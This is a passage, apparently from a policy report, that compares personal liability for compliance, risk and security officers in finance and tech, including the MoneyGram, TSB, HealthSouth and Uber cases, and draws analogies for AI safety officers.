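In the United States, the duty to report falls on the bank. It must appoint a compliance officer, but that officer is not automatically guilty of an offense when a report is late. Banks generally have to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, for suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more.

The bank must file a report within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may justify one. If it has no suspect at that point, it can take another 30 days to identify one. In the café case the bank knows its customer, so the 30-day limit applies. If the clerk's warning on 1 March counts as detection, the report is due on 31 March. But regulators allow a bank some time to review an alert before the 30 days start, so a bank that found reason to suspect the payment on 10 March would have until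 9 April. The money would have left the bank well before then, because American banks do not generally need government consent to make a suspicious payment. But they must telephone the authorities at once about activity that needs immediate attention, such as a laundering scheme in progress.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | The nominated officer personally, after an internal warning | The bank |
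| Fault needed to punish an individual | Reasonable grounds for suspicion are enough | Wilful violation |
| Deadline | As soon as practicable | 30 days, or 60 if no suspect is known |
| Maximum prison term for failing to report | 5 years | 5 years, or 10 in aggravated cases |
| Revealing that a report exists | A crime if likely to harm an investigation | A crime |
| Protection from customers' lawsuits | For consent requests made in good faith | For the bank and its staff; courts disagree on whether good faith is required |

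American secrecy rules let banks tell customers more than banks used to assume. The law firm Sidley says recent guidance lets a bank discuss the facts behind a suspicious transaction, as long as it does not reveal that a report exists. The bank can also tell customers that it closed their account over suspected fraud, although they may guess that it filed a report.

### Thomas Haider and MoneyGram

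The best-known American case against a compliance officer is that of Thomas Haider, who was chief compliance officer of MoneyGram, a money transfer company, from 2003 to May 2008. He ran both its Fraud Department, which collected customers' complaints, and the department responsible for anti-money-laundering compliance.

Swindlers had taken money from thousands of customers, many of them elderly. According to FinCEN, they called or wrote to say that the customer had won a lottery or qualified for a loan, but had to send a fee through MoneyGram first. Some of the outlets that paid out the money were complicit in the fraud.

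By March 2007, Haider had a draft policy for disciplining or closing high-fraud MoneyGram outlets, according to a 2017 press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement Of Bank Secrecy Act Suit*. The Sales Department objected, and MoneyGram never adopted the policy while he worked there.

In April 2007 the director of fraud sent Haider and other senior managers spreadsheets on 49 Canadian outlets that accounted for about 58% of all reported fraud on transfers to Canada over six months. James Ugoh owned or operated four of them, which had drawn 150 complaints and cost customers more than $300,000. Ugoh later pleaded guilty to crimes relating to consumer fraud. Haider had the final say on closing outlets, but left the vast majority of the 49 open after the Sales Department pushed back.

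The Fraud Department counted complaints against each outlet, but Haider had organised the programme so that the analysts who wrote suspicious activity reports (SARs) generally did not receive those counts. MoneyGram therefore filed no SARs on many outlets that its own staff had identified as suspicious.

MoneyGram settled with prosecutors in November 2012 and forfeited $100 million. In December 2014, more than six years after Haider left, FinCEN imposed a $1 million penalty on him. It also asked a court to ban him from working for any financial institution for a number of years.

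Haider argued that the law required companies, not their employees, to run an anti-money-laundering programme. The judge rejected this argument on 8 January 2016 in *U.S. Department of the Treasury v. Thomas E. Haider* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2016). The statute's general penalty clause covers any partner, director, officer or employee who wilfully violates the rules, and the programme requirement is not among its listed exceptions. WilmerHale's *AML Litigation and Individual Liability* (2016) described the ruling as apparently the first court decision in a FinCEN civil action. The ruling only allowed the case to continue, and the judge did not decide whether Haider had done what FinCEN alleged.

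The possible fine for the defective programme was $4.75 million, at $25,000 a day for the 190 days of conduct still recent enough to penalize. FinCEN also alleged more than 40 failures to file SARs on time, each punishable by a fine of up to $25,000.

The case ended without a trial in May 2017, when Haider agreed to pay $250,000 and accept a three-year ban from compliance work at money transmitters, a much narrower ban than FinCEN had sought. He admitted leaving the suspicious outlets open, failing to adopt a closure policy, and keeping the complaint data from the analysts. Prosecutors' summary of his admissions does not include acting wilfully. Crowell's *A $250,000 Settlement with FinCEN Puts AML Compliance Officers in the Cross-Hairs* (2017) describes the fine as probably the largest FinCEN had ever imposed on an individual. The settlement also ended Haider's counterclaim that the government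 had leaked details of its investigation to the press.

Schrantz, Giovanola and Spiegel, in *Personal Liability for Compliance Officer in MoneyGram Settlement*, asked whether the outcome would motivate compliance officers or deter people from the job. The case is a poor example for the objection that officers take the blame for decisions they cannot control, because Haider could have closed the outlets but gave way to colleagues whose job was to sell. It does show how a penalty on one officer can leave out others who shared in the decision, since nobody from the Sales Department was a defendant. A penalty that comes nine years after an officer has left can do little to speed up reports, except by frightening the officer's successors.

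### Crying wolf

Officers who fear penalties may report too much. Előd Takáts modelled how this happens in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2007). In his model, a bank can judge how suspicious a payment is but cannot prove that judgement to the government. The government uses the bank's reports to choose whom to investigate, and it fines the bank if it later discovers laundering that the bank did not report. Even a careful bank will miss some laundering, so it protects itself by reporting payments that it thinks are probably innocent.

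A hypothetical bank that handles 10,000 payments illustrates the effect. The bank estimates that 100 of the payments each have a 50% chance of being criminal, and that the other 9,900 each have a 0.1% chance. Each report costs £100 to prepare, and investigators have time for 100 cases.

If the expected fine for an unreported criminal payment is £20,000, not reporting an ordinary payment costs the bank £20 on average, which is less than the cost of a report. The bank therefore reports only the 100 suspicious payments, and investigators can expect to find about 50 crimes among them. If the fine rises to £1 million, not reporting an ordinary payment costs £1,000 on average, so the bank reports all 10,000 payments. The reports then include every criminal payment, but investigators cannot tell which ones are suspicious. If they pick 100 at random, they should expect to find fewer than one crime.

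Having no fine would be no better, because the bank would report nothing. Takáts recommended lower fines and a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of £1,000 would make ordinary payments too expensive to report, even with the £1 million fine, while the 100 bad ones would still be well worth reporting.

Personal liability should make over-reporting worse. The bank pays the £100 for each report, while the officer pays nothing and might go to prison for failing to file. By this reasoning, British officers should over-report more than American ones.

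The totals don't clearly show that the threat of prison leads to more reporting. American institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal year 2025, according to OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops*, or roughly 14 for every 1,000 people. British businesses filed 866,616 in the year to March 2025, or between 12 and 13 per 1,000. The comparison is crude, since Britain has no $5,000 minimum and the two countries' banks do different business. American banks also face large corporate fines, and FinCEN alone imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal year 2025. Those fines may frighten compliance departments as much as a prison sentence that prosecutors hardly ever seek.

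| Period | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Year to March 2022 | | 901,255 |
| Year to March 2024 | | About 872,000 |
| Fiscal year to September 2024 | 4.7 million | |
| Year to March 2025 | | 866,616 |
| Fiscal year to September 2025 | 4.8 million | |

US filings averaged 12,870 reports a day in 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total, 4.1 million for calendar year 2025, but also reports annual growth of about 8%. WiredGov's *Suspicious Activity Report (SARs) Annual Report 2022* (2023) shows that British filings peaked in the year to March 2022, and they have fallen gradually since.

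High volume alone does not prove that officers file defensively. Fraud has grown, and software now flags payments that a clerk would once have missed. Ten institutions filed about 45% of American SARs in fiscal year 2024, according to FinCEN (2025), so a policy change at a few large banks could move the national total.

### How many reports investigators use

A better test of defensive reporting is whether anyone uses the reports. Estimates of their use vary enormously, partly because they measure different things and partly because they come from organisations with different interests.

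American authorities count how many of their investigations draw on reports. According to FinCEN's own figures, relayed by RegReport (2024), about 15.4% of active FBI investigations in fiscal year 2023 were directly linked to SARs or to currency transaction reports, which banks file automatically for large cash payments. The Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators claim that 94% of their cases in fiscal year 2025 involved one of the two kinds of report, according to The Business of Getting Paid's *IRS-CI Used Bank Secrecy Act Data in 94% of Cases*. Both agencies receive this data free of charge and have little reason to understate its value.

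These percentages also do not measure how many reports go unused. If 1,000 investigations each used one report out of 4.8 million, every investigation would have benefited, but 99.98% of the reports would have gone unused.

The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 banks for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). The banks had filed more than 640,000 SARs in a year, and the survey found that law enforcement followed up a median of 4% of them. This must be an undercount, because an investigator can read a report without contacting the bank. The banks also had an interest in reporting a low figure, because they wanted lighter rules.

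Europol, the EU's police agency, found in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that authorities investigated only around 10% of suspicious transaction reports further, a share that had hardly changed since 2006. This estimate is old but probably the best available, since Europol works with the police forces that receive the reports and had no obvious interest in making the reports look useless.

If one report in ten leads to further investigation, officers are filing many that do not. Some of these are unavoidable when officers must report suspicions, since most suspicions are wrong. The figure doesn't show how many of the other nine came from an honest suspicion and how many from an officer protecting themselves.

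### The authorities' reply, and recent reforms

The authorities reply that a report can be useful long after anyone files it. Investigators search the collected reports by name, address or account number, so a report that looked trivial in 2025 may connect two suspects in 2027. American tax investigators ran 3.9 million such searches in a year. This is a good answer to Takáts's model, in which investigators use reports only to choose whom to look at next, but a weaker one in cases like the café's, where the money leaves the country unless someone reads the report within days.

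British officials also point to the suspected criminal assets they restrain. These reached a record £383 million in the year to March 2025, much of it as a result of requests for consent, according to the payments news site The Paypers.

Britain has reduced the number of small cases in which banks need consent. A bank can make many suspicious payments without consent if they are below a threshold, which rose from £250 to £1,000 in 2023 and to £3,000 in July 2025. Under the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, a bank that is closing a suspicious customer's account can also return a small balance without consent. The bank still has to report its suspicion, but neither it nor the NCA has to act quickly when the sum is small.

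The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024* claims that the 2023 change reduced the number of requests with "no marked impact" on the assets denied to criminals. The same report puts those assets at £240 million, down from £305.7 million two years earlier, which casts some doubt on the claim. The record total a year later supports the claim better, although more police resources also contributed to it. In December 2025 the NCA's financial intelligence unit replaced all its earlier guidance on reporting, according to Comsure's *December 2025 Important updates to UK SARs guidance* (2026).

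In October 2025 FinCEN and the US banking agencies clarified that a bank does not have to document every decision not to file a suspicious activity report. That removes one reason to file when in doubt, because filing a report could be less trouble than justifying in writing why the bank didn't.

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a broader reform that would let banks concentrate on higher-risk customers and activities (FinCEN, 2026). FinCEN accepts in the proposal that banks cannot detect and report everything, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026). Banking regulators would also have to consult FinCEN before taking significant enforcement action against a bank over money laundering controls. But the proposal does not revise the SAR requirements themselves, according to the consultancy K2 Integrity. Given the Haider case, a compliance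 officer would still be safer filing a doubtful report than having to justify years later why they didn't file one.

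## Senior managers and certifying officers in finance

A money laundering reporting officer is responsible for one kind of report, but under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each of a bank's top executives is responsible for a whole part of its business. A regulator can fine or ban an executive who did too little to keep that part within the rules.

Parliament created the regime after the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to a collective decision. The regime has covered banks since 7 March 2016, insurers since December 2018 and most other financial firms since December 2019. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, uses it to keep banks and insurers financially sound, and the FCA uses it to supervise how firms treat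 customers and behave in markets.

### Approval and the statement of responsibilities

Before appointing a chief executive or head of risk, a bank must check that the candidate is "fit and proper", meaning honest, competent and financially sound, and get the regulators' approval. The law gives the regulators three months to decide, but they already work to a two-month target, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026).

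The bank also submits a statement of responsibilities, which lists what the candidate will be in charge of, and keeps a map of how all the statements fit together. A regulator trying to find out who at a bank had delayed a notice would start with the statements.

Each year, the bank itself certifies that less senior staff who could cause significant harm are fit for their jobs. Regulators do not approve these people individually. This certification is different from signing a statement that the company complies.

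### What the regulator must prove

Section 66A of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* gives the FCA three ways to establish misconduct, and a parallel section covers the PRA. The first two are that a person broke the regulator's conduct rules or was knowingly concerned in the firm's own breach. The third, which lawyers call the duty of responsibility, applies only to senior managers. The table applies this duty to the invented case, as if a similar law covered AI developers.

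| What the regulator must prove | The safety officer and the email of 5 March |
|---|---|
| The person was a senior manager of the firm | The officer held an approved post |
| The firm broke a regulatory requirement | The developer reported the break-in too late |
| The person was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred | The officer's statement of responsibilities covered incident reports |
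| The person did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach | The officer did not pass the email on |

The regulator does not have to show that the officer understood the email. Whether a manager acted reasonably depends on their post, what they knew or should have known, and what they did about it. Managers can delegate work, but they have to choose a suitable person and keep checking the work. The FCA's *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action*, part of its enforcement policy, describes action against senior managers as a key deterrent and allows the regulator to pursue the manager, the firm or both.

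The fines have no fixed maximum. FCA rules forbid a firm to pay an employee's fine and forbid insurance against it, although insurance can cover legal costs. This largely solves the problem of indemnification. A separate offence carries up to seven years in prison, though nobody appears to have been convicted of it. It applies to senior managers whose decisions cause a bank to fail, if their conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected.

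### The duty to tell the regulator

Senior managers also have a personal duty to disclose anything the FCA or PRA would reasonably expect to be told about, even if the regulator has not asked. The duty covers both incidents and violations, which makes it broader than any of the AI reporting laws, but it has no deadline in hours or days.

The FCA relied partly on this duty in its case against Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays. In 2019 Staley approved a letter in which the bank told the FCA that he did not have a close relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Emails showed that the two had been close. The FCA decided to ban him from senior posts in finance and fine him £1.8 million. In June 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban and reduced the fine to about £1.1 million.

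Staley's case concerned a misleading answer to a question from the regulator. A manager who kept quiet would be harder to punish, because the regulator would have to find out about the problem some other way and then show that the manager should have realized the regulator would want to know.

### Why Parliament dropped the reversed burden of proof

Parliament first enacted a harsher version of the duty of responsibility. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* as it stood on 7 March 2016, the regulator had to prove only the first three elements in the table. The manager was then guilty of misconduct unless they satisfied the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps.

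The Treasury announced in October 2015 that it would abandon this reversed burden. It was about to extend the regime from banks to tens of thousands of other firms, many of them small, and considered the reversal disproportionate for them. Lawyers had also questioned whether the reversal was compatible with the right to a fair hearing. The Labour opposition accused the government of giving in to the banks, which had lobbied against it. Parliament changed the law in 2016. Better Regulation's *Misconduct* (2016) reproduces the amendment, which requires the regulator to prove that a senior manager did not take reasonable steps.

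Andrew Bailey, who ran the PRA at the time, said the change made little difference to the substance of the regime. He was mostly right about cases with good records, because the engineer's email would be strong evidence against the safety officer under either version.

The burden of proof matters more when records are missing. Suppose the officer claims to have warned the chief executive in person, but she does not remember it and nobody took a note. The officer would probably lose under a reversed burden, while the regulator would probably lose under present law. A reversed burden therefore gives managers a strong reason to keep records, though they would write some of them only to protect themselves and not all would be useful to an investigator.

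### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

The best-documented test of reasonable steps is the case of Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers. TSB ran on its former owner Lloyds' computer systems. Its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, wanted to move it to a version of Sabadell's own platform, which Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run.

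Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB in October 2015. His statement of responsibilities put him in charge of designing and managing the migration, and he was also responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS. SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers, with which TSB had no direct contracts.

TSB had several warnings. A few services that it moved early, including mobile banking and cash machines, ran into trouble. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), a report that Abarca helped to produce in October 2017 found that tests had missed some defects and that recovery from failures was too slow. That month, the chief risk officer told the board that TSB still could not understand its full exposure to SABIS's services and suppliers. SABIS had not finished its system for managing those suppliers by February 2018.

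The decisive paperwork took two weeks.

| Date in 2018 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 April | SABIS asked its four critical suppliers to confirm that they were ready |
| 5 April | SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was confident; three suppliers had confirmed and some tests remained |
| 10 April | The fourth supplier confirmed; the board met to decide whether to give up its fallback, a copy of the Lloyds system |
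| 17 April | The remaining SABIS tests finished; Abarca attested to the board that SABIS was ready |
| 18 April | The board considered the final recommendation, and TSB decided to go ahead |
| 20–22 April | TSB moved to the new platform |

The data arrived intact, but many customers could not access their money. Online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did technology in the branches. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took about eight months to resolve it fully. Returning to the Lloyds system was by then practically impossible.

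Abarca had relied on SABIS's letter of 5 April, much of which was a forecast. SABIS wrote that it felt "comfortable" that the outstanding tests would not reveal any cause for concern, and that its suppliers were confident. All but one of the suppliers' own confirmations listed unfinished tasks or tests. TSB did not receive those confirmations directly at the time, and Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined them critically.

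Abarca then passed the assurance to the board in an attestation with one paragraph on SABIS, which ended: "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The memorandum recommending the migration ran to 972 pages. The letter itself was in a virtual data room but not in the board's papers, so the directors were relying on Abarca's assurance.

The PRA's criticisms amount to a list of what he should have done:

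- reassess SABIS's ability to do the job after the early services went wrong
- find out whether SABIS was really testing and monitoring its suppliers
- ask SABIS and the critical suppliers for fresh confirmation once they had finished the outstanding work
- consider whether the letter justified what he was about to tell the board

None of these required special expertise, and Abarca had the authority to do all of them.

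The PRA faulted Abarca for asking too few questions, a standard close to negligence, and did not find him dishonest or reckless. He had been instrumental in postponing the migration from November 2017, and outside consultants had written more than 40 reports on the programme. The PRA found that his failings contributed significantly to the disruption, but it did not claim that a second letter from SABIS would have exposed the direct causes, which were mostly faults of configuration, capacity and coding.

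His penalty was £116,600, or 15% of his £777,357 income in the previous tax year. A 30% discount for settling early cut it to £81,620, about five and a half weeks' pay. The PRA's notice came five years after the migration and imposed no ban. TSB paid £48.65 million to the two regulators, according to Mishcon de Reya's *First SMCR fine imposed for failed IT migration in 2018* (2023).

AI safety officers depend on similar letters. Suppose a contractor wrote that it expected the test network to be isolated by 1 March 2027, and the safety officer told the board that the network was isolated. Under the PRA's standard, the officer should have asked for the isolation test results, even if they honestly trusted the contractor.

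### How many cases, and what effect

Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank* (2023) describes the Abarca case as the first action against a senior manager for breach of the Senior Manager Conduct Rules. Mishcon de Reya's title wrongly calls it the first fine under the whole regime. The FCA and PRA had already fined Staley £642,430 in 2018, under a conduct rule that applies to most bank staff, for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower at Barclays.

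The regulators do not appear to publish a running total of completed cases. On 27 April 2022 the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*. The firm expected more fines within one to two years of the Abarca case, but published penalties against senior managers under the regime have remained rare. Abarca's penalty was for breaking a conduct rule, so it did not test the duty of responsibility in section 66A.

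A low count of fines might mean that the regime deters misconduct or that it rarely catches anyone. In a PRA evaluation published in December 2020, about 95% of the firms surveyed thought the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. These firms had good reason to answer favourably because the PRA regulates them. The finding also measures opinions, not whether firms broke fewer rules or reported problems sooner.

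Testing the effect on conduct properly would be hard. Researchers could compare banks, which joined in 2016, with insurers and other firms that joined later, but other rules for banks also changed in those years.

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) provides better evidence on personal liability, from New England bankers between 1867 and 1880. These bankers could lose personal wealth if their bank failed, but new marital property laws protected the assets of wives who married after the laws passed. Banks whose managers had married under the new laws, and so had less to lose, took more risk and did worse in the depression of the 1870s. The study supports the claim that personal exposure makes bankers more careful. But those bankers could lose much of their household's wealth, which is a far larger penalty than the little over a month's pay that Abarca lost.

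### The reforms of 2026

The government and both regulators want to halve the regime's administrative burden while keeping senior managers accountable. The first changes took effect on 24 April 2026. According to the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026), a bank with an unexpected vacancy now has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement. Previously it had to obtain approval within that time. The replacement can stay in the post until the regulator decides, and the conduct rules apply to them in the meantime.

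Larger changes need legislation. The government intends to remove the yearly certification of staff from the statute and leave regulators to design something lighter. Banks complained that certification led to thousands of individual assessments and had become a formality. For some senior posts, a bank could notify the regulator of an appointment without waiting for approval. The government also plans to remove the detailed statutory rules on statements of responsibilities, although regulators could keep similar requirements in their own rulebooks. None of these proposals changes the duty of responsibility.

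The government plans to repeal the requirement that firms notify the regulator when they discipline someone for breaking a conduct rule, and to let the regulators decide what firms should report. Many firms told HM Treasury that the requirement captured trivial cases and that they could not tell what the regulators did with the information. Bank compliance officers could make a similar complaint about suspicious activity reports.

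The consultation drew 58 responses, mostly from the industry. Several firms said personal accountability put off foreign candidates, particularly Americans. This gives some support to the worry that liability drives capable people away, but these firms wanted lighter rules and did not say how many candidates they had lost.

### Banks' use of AI

British regulators have applied the existing regime to banks' use of AI instead of creating a senior manager post for it. When the FCA and PRA asked in 2022 whether they should add a responsibility for AI, most respondents thought it unnecessary. Banks use AI in lending, fraud detection, customer service and many other areas, each of which already has a senior manager. The chief operations officer is usually responsible for technology, and the chief risk officer for overall controls. A head of AI might have had less authority than the head of lending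 over a bad lending model.

In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published in January, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects senior managers to have about AI that could harm customers. The committee concluded that the regulators were not doing enough to manage the risks, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026) reports that the Treasury, the FCA and the Bank of England all denied that they were waiting to see what happened. They replied that their existing rules already cover AI.

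The Mills Review, led by an FCA executive director and published by the FCA in July 2026, also left the accountability model unchanged. *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026) reports that no respondent wanted the model changed. None of the seven recommendations on the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) page proposes a new post. The FCA is expected to publish a guide to good and poor practice with AI later in 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026).

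TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* explains that the review found senior managers' accountability holds up while people stay closely involved in what the AI does, but is weaker for more autonomous systems, whose workings are harder to see. CMS's *The Mills Review* describes the meaning of "reasonable steps" for such systems as an open question. If an agent approves thousands of loans an hour, no manager can review each one. Reasonable steps would presumably include limits on what the agent can do, tests before its release, and monitoring that can stop it.

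The case against a separate AI post is much weaker at a frontier developer than at a bank. A bank uses AI tools in different departments, but a frontier developer's main product is the model, so one officer could plausibly oversee its safety.

### Signing the accounts in the United States

After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every public company to certify its financial reports.

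Under section 302, both officers certify in each quarterly and annual report that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that the accounts fairly present the company's condition. They also take responsibility for internal controls and must confirm that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in those controls and about any fraud involving managers. This last requirement works as an internal violation report due every quarter. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can bring civil cases over false certificates.

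Section 906 requires a second, shorter certificate and adds criminal penalties. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the Act's requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the officer does so wilfully, the maximum is 20 years and $5 million. Carelessness is not a crime under the section, so a US officer in Abarca's position who signed in good faith would not have committed an offence.

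The first chief executive to stand trial on such a charge was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals that had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five people who had served as its chief financial officer pleaded guilty. One of them, Weston Smith, testified that he had wanted to resign in 2002 to avoid signing the new certificate, but that Scrushy had talked him into signing.

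Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had committed the fraud, had hidden it from him, and were now blaming him to get shorter sentences. In June 2005 a jury in Birmingham, Alabama, acquitted him on every count. His signature proved that he had certified false accounts, but prosecutors still had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he knew they were false.

The civil cases against him were more successful. In 2007 he agreed to pay $81 million to settle with the SEC, which also barred him from running a public company. Two years later a state judge considered much the same evidence as in the criminal case, where he had been acquitted, but applied the lower civil standard of proof. The judge found him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay shareholders nearly $2.9 billion.

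Section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley also applies to officers who were not at fault. If a company has to correct its accounts because of misconduct, the SEC can make the chief executive and finance chief repay a year's bonuses and profits from share sales. Maynard Jenkins, former chief executive of the car parts retailer CSK Auto, returned $2.8 million in 2011, although the SEC did not accuse him of taking part in the fraud. Because he would not have earned that money on honest accounts, taking it back is easier to defend than fining or imprisoning an officer who was not at fault.

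### Whether signing changed conduct

Investors' reactions to the first certificates are one indirect test, since they don't measure what executives did. In the summer of 2002 the SEC ordered the heads of several hundred large companies to swear to their recent accounts. Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, found that the shares of 42 banking groups rose when their executives certified. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied a wider range of companies and found no clear effect. Perhaps a signature told investors more about banks, whose assets are harder for outsiders to judge.

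*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that companies relied less on accounting judgements to flatter their profits after the Act. But they more often changed the business itself to reach a target, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Such tactics can cost shareholders more than a flattering estimate, but an officer can honestly certify the resulting accounts. The study cannot isolate the effect of certification, because the Act also created a new regulator for auditors and required companies to assess their internal controls.

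In 2021 a journal retracted a well-known paper that had seemed to show that signatures directly affect honesty. Shu, Mazar and colleagues had reported in 2012 that people filled in forms more truthfully if they signed a declaration at the top instead of the bottom. Several of the same researchers failed to reproduce the result in 2020, and the retraction came after other researchers showed that some of the 2012 paper's data was fabricated.

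Certification probably has more effect through what officers do before they sign. Many American chief executives and finance chiefs ask the managers below them to sign their own certificates, and some of those managers ask their staff to do the same. This can reveal a problem if someone lower down refuses to sign, but it can also produce confident letters that nobody has checked, like the one Abarca relied on.

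## Security chiefs and breach notification

A chief information security officer protects a company's computers and data, and is often one of the first people to learn of a break-in. An AI safety officer would be in much the same position. In two well-known cases, American authorities took security chiefs to court. Joseph Sullivan of Uber hid a breach, and a jury convicted him of two felonies. A regulator sued Tim Brown of SolarWinds, mainly over what the company had told the public about its security, but later dropped the case.

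### The breach that Uber hid

In 2014 a hacker found a login key in code posted publicly online and used it to download personal data from Uber, the ride-hailing company. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation. In May 2015 it demanded information about Uber's security, including any other unauthorized access, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*. Uber had hired Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, the month before.

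Sullivan helped answer the FTC's questions and testified to it under oath on 4 November 2016. Ten days later, hackers emailed him to say they had stolen Uber's data and wanted money. They had got in much as the first hacker had, using keys they found in Uber's code. They had records on about 57 million users and drivers, including some 600,000 driver's licence numbers.

Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out". His team disguised the ransom as a payment from Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewards outside researchers for finding security flaws. In December 2016 Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin. In return they agreed to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement that falsely stated they had taken no data. They signed under pseudonyms, so Uber had them sign again in January 2017, after identifying them.

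Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed. He did not tell Uber's general counsel or the FTC. He also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it was not. Uber then reached a preliminary settlement with the FTC. Prosecutors' press releases date the settlement to the summer of 2016, before the breach, so the correct year is presumably 2017.

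Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Kalanick in 2017 and asked what had happened. Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had not downloaded any data. When Khosrowshahi learned the truth, he fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach that November. In the meantime, the hackers had broken into Lynda.com, a site for online courses, and tried to ransom its data too. A prompt report to the authorities might have prevented the second attack.

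### Sullivan's conviction and appeal

Prosecutors charged Sullivan in August 2020. Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023) describes this as probably the first time a security executive had faced criminal charges for mishandling a breach. Prosecutors dropped three counts of wire fraud before the trial, and in October 2022 the jury convicted him of the two remaining charges.

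One charge was obstruction of a federal agency's proceeding, which carries up to five years in prison. To convict, the jury had to find that Sullivan knew about the FTC's investigation and intentionally and corruptly tried to impede it. The other charge was misprision of a felony, which carries up to three years. It applies to someone who knows that another person committed a felony, takes steps to conceal it and doesn't tell the authorities. In this case, the hackers had committed the felony.

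Prosecutors sought a 15-month prison sentence for Joe Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, according to SecurityWeek's *Former Uber CSO Joe Sullivan Avoids Prison Time Over Data Breach Cover-Up*. In May 2023, Judge William Orrick sentenced him to three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine. Orrick warned that the next defendant in a similar case would go to prison "even if the defendant had the character of Pope Francis" (Sauer, Duva and Laing, 2026, *Brief for the United States in Opposition*). Prosecutors did not charge Travis Kalanick, who was Uber's chief executive at the time of the breach.

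A federal appeals court upheld both convictions in March 2025 and amended its opinion that November. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 29 June 2026 (*Order List*, 2026).

Sullivan argued that the duty to inform the FTC belonged to Uber, so a jury could not convict him just for withholding information. In *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan*, Judge McKeown (2025) did not decide whether he was right. She wrote that, either way, the jury must have found that he wilfully caused Uber to break its own duty, which was enough to convict him. An officer can therefore be guilty of a federal crime because of a company's silence, even if only the company had to report. Prosecutors could not use this reasoning to enforce California's SB 53, because its penalties are civil.

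The court also rejected the argument that the non-disclosure agreement had made the hack legal after the fact, because the hackers did not have permission when they got in. Sullivan had told Kalanick, but that was no defence either. An officer who passes a warning to the chief executive may have met Delaware's duty of oversight, but can still go to prison for helping the company deceive a federal agency.

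In the invented case, the safety officer who ignored the email of 5 March would be in much less danger than Sullivan was. The officer concealed nothing, and no federal agency had an open investigation to obstruct. Misprision would not fit well either, because an AI agent is not a person who can commit a felony. If the officer had deleted the email after an agency started asking questions, the case would be closer to Sullivan's.

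### Tim Brown and SolarWinds

SolarWinds makes software that companies and governments use to manage their networks. Hackers, whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence, hid malicious code in the software's updates, and SolarWinds disclosed the attack in December 2020. Brown led the company's security work at the time and became its chief information security officer soon afterwards.

In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and Brown. It accused them of overstating the company's security and failing to disclose known risks, according to The Hacker News' *SEC Drops SolarWinds Case After Years* (2025). A "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website had assured customers that the company used strong passwords and controlled who could access its systems. The SEC alleged that Brown knew from internal assessments that neither claim was true. It asked the court to impose a fine and bar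 him from serving as an officer or director of a public company.

In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's claims.

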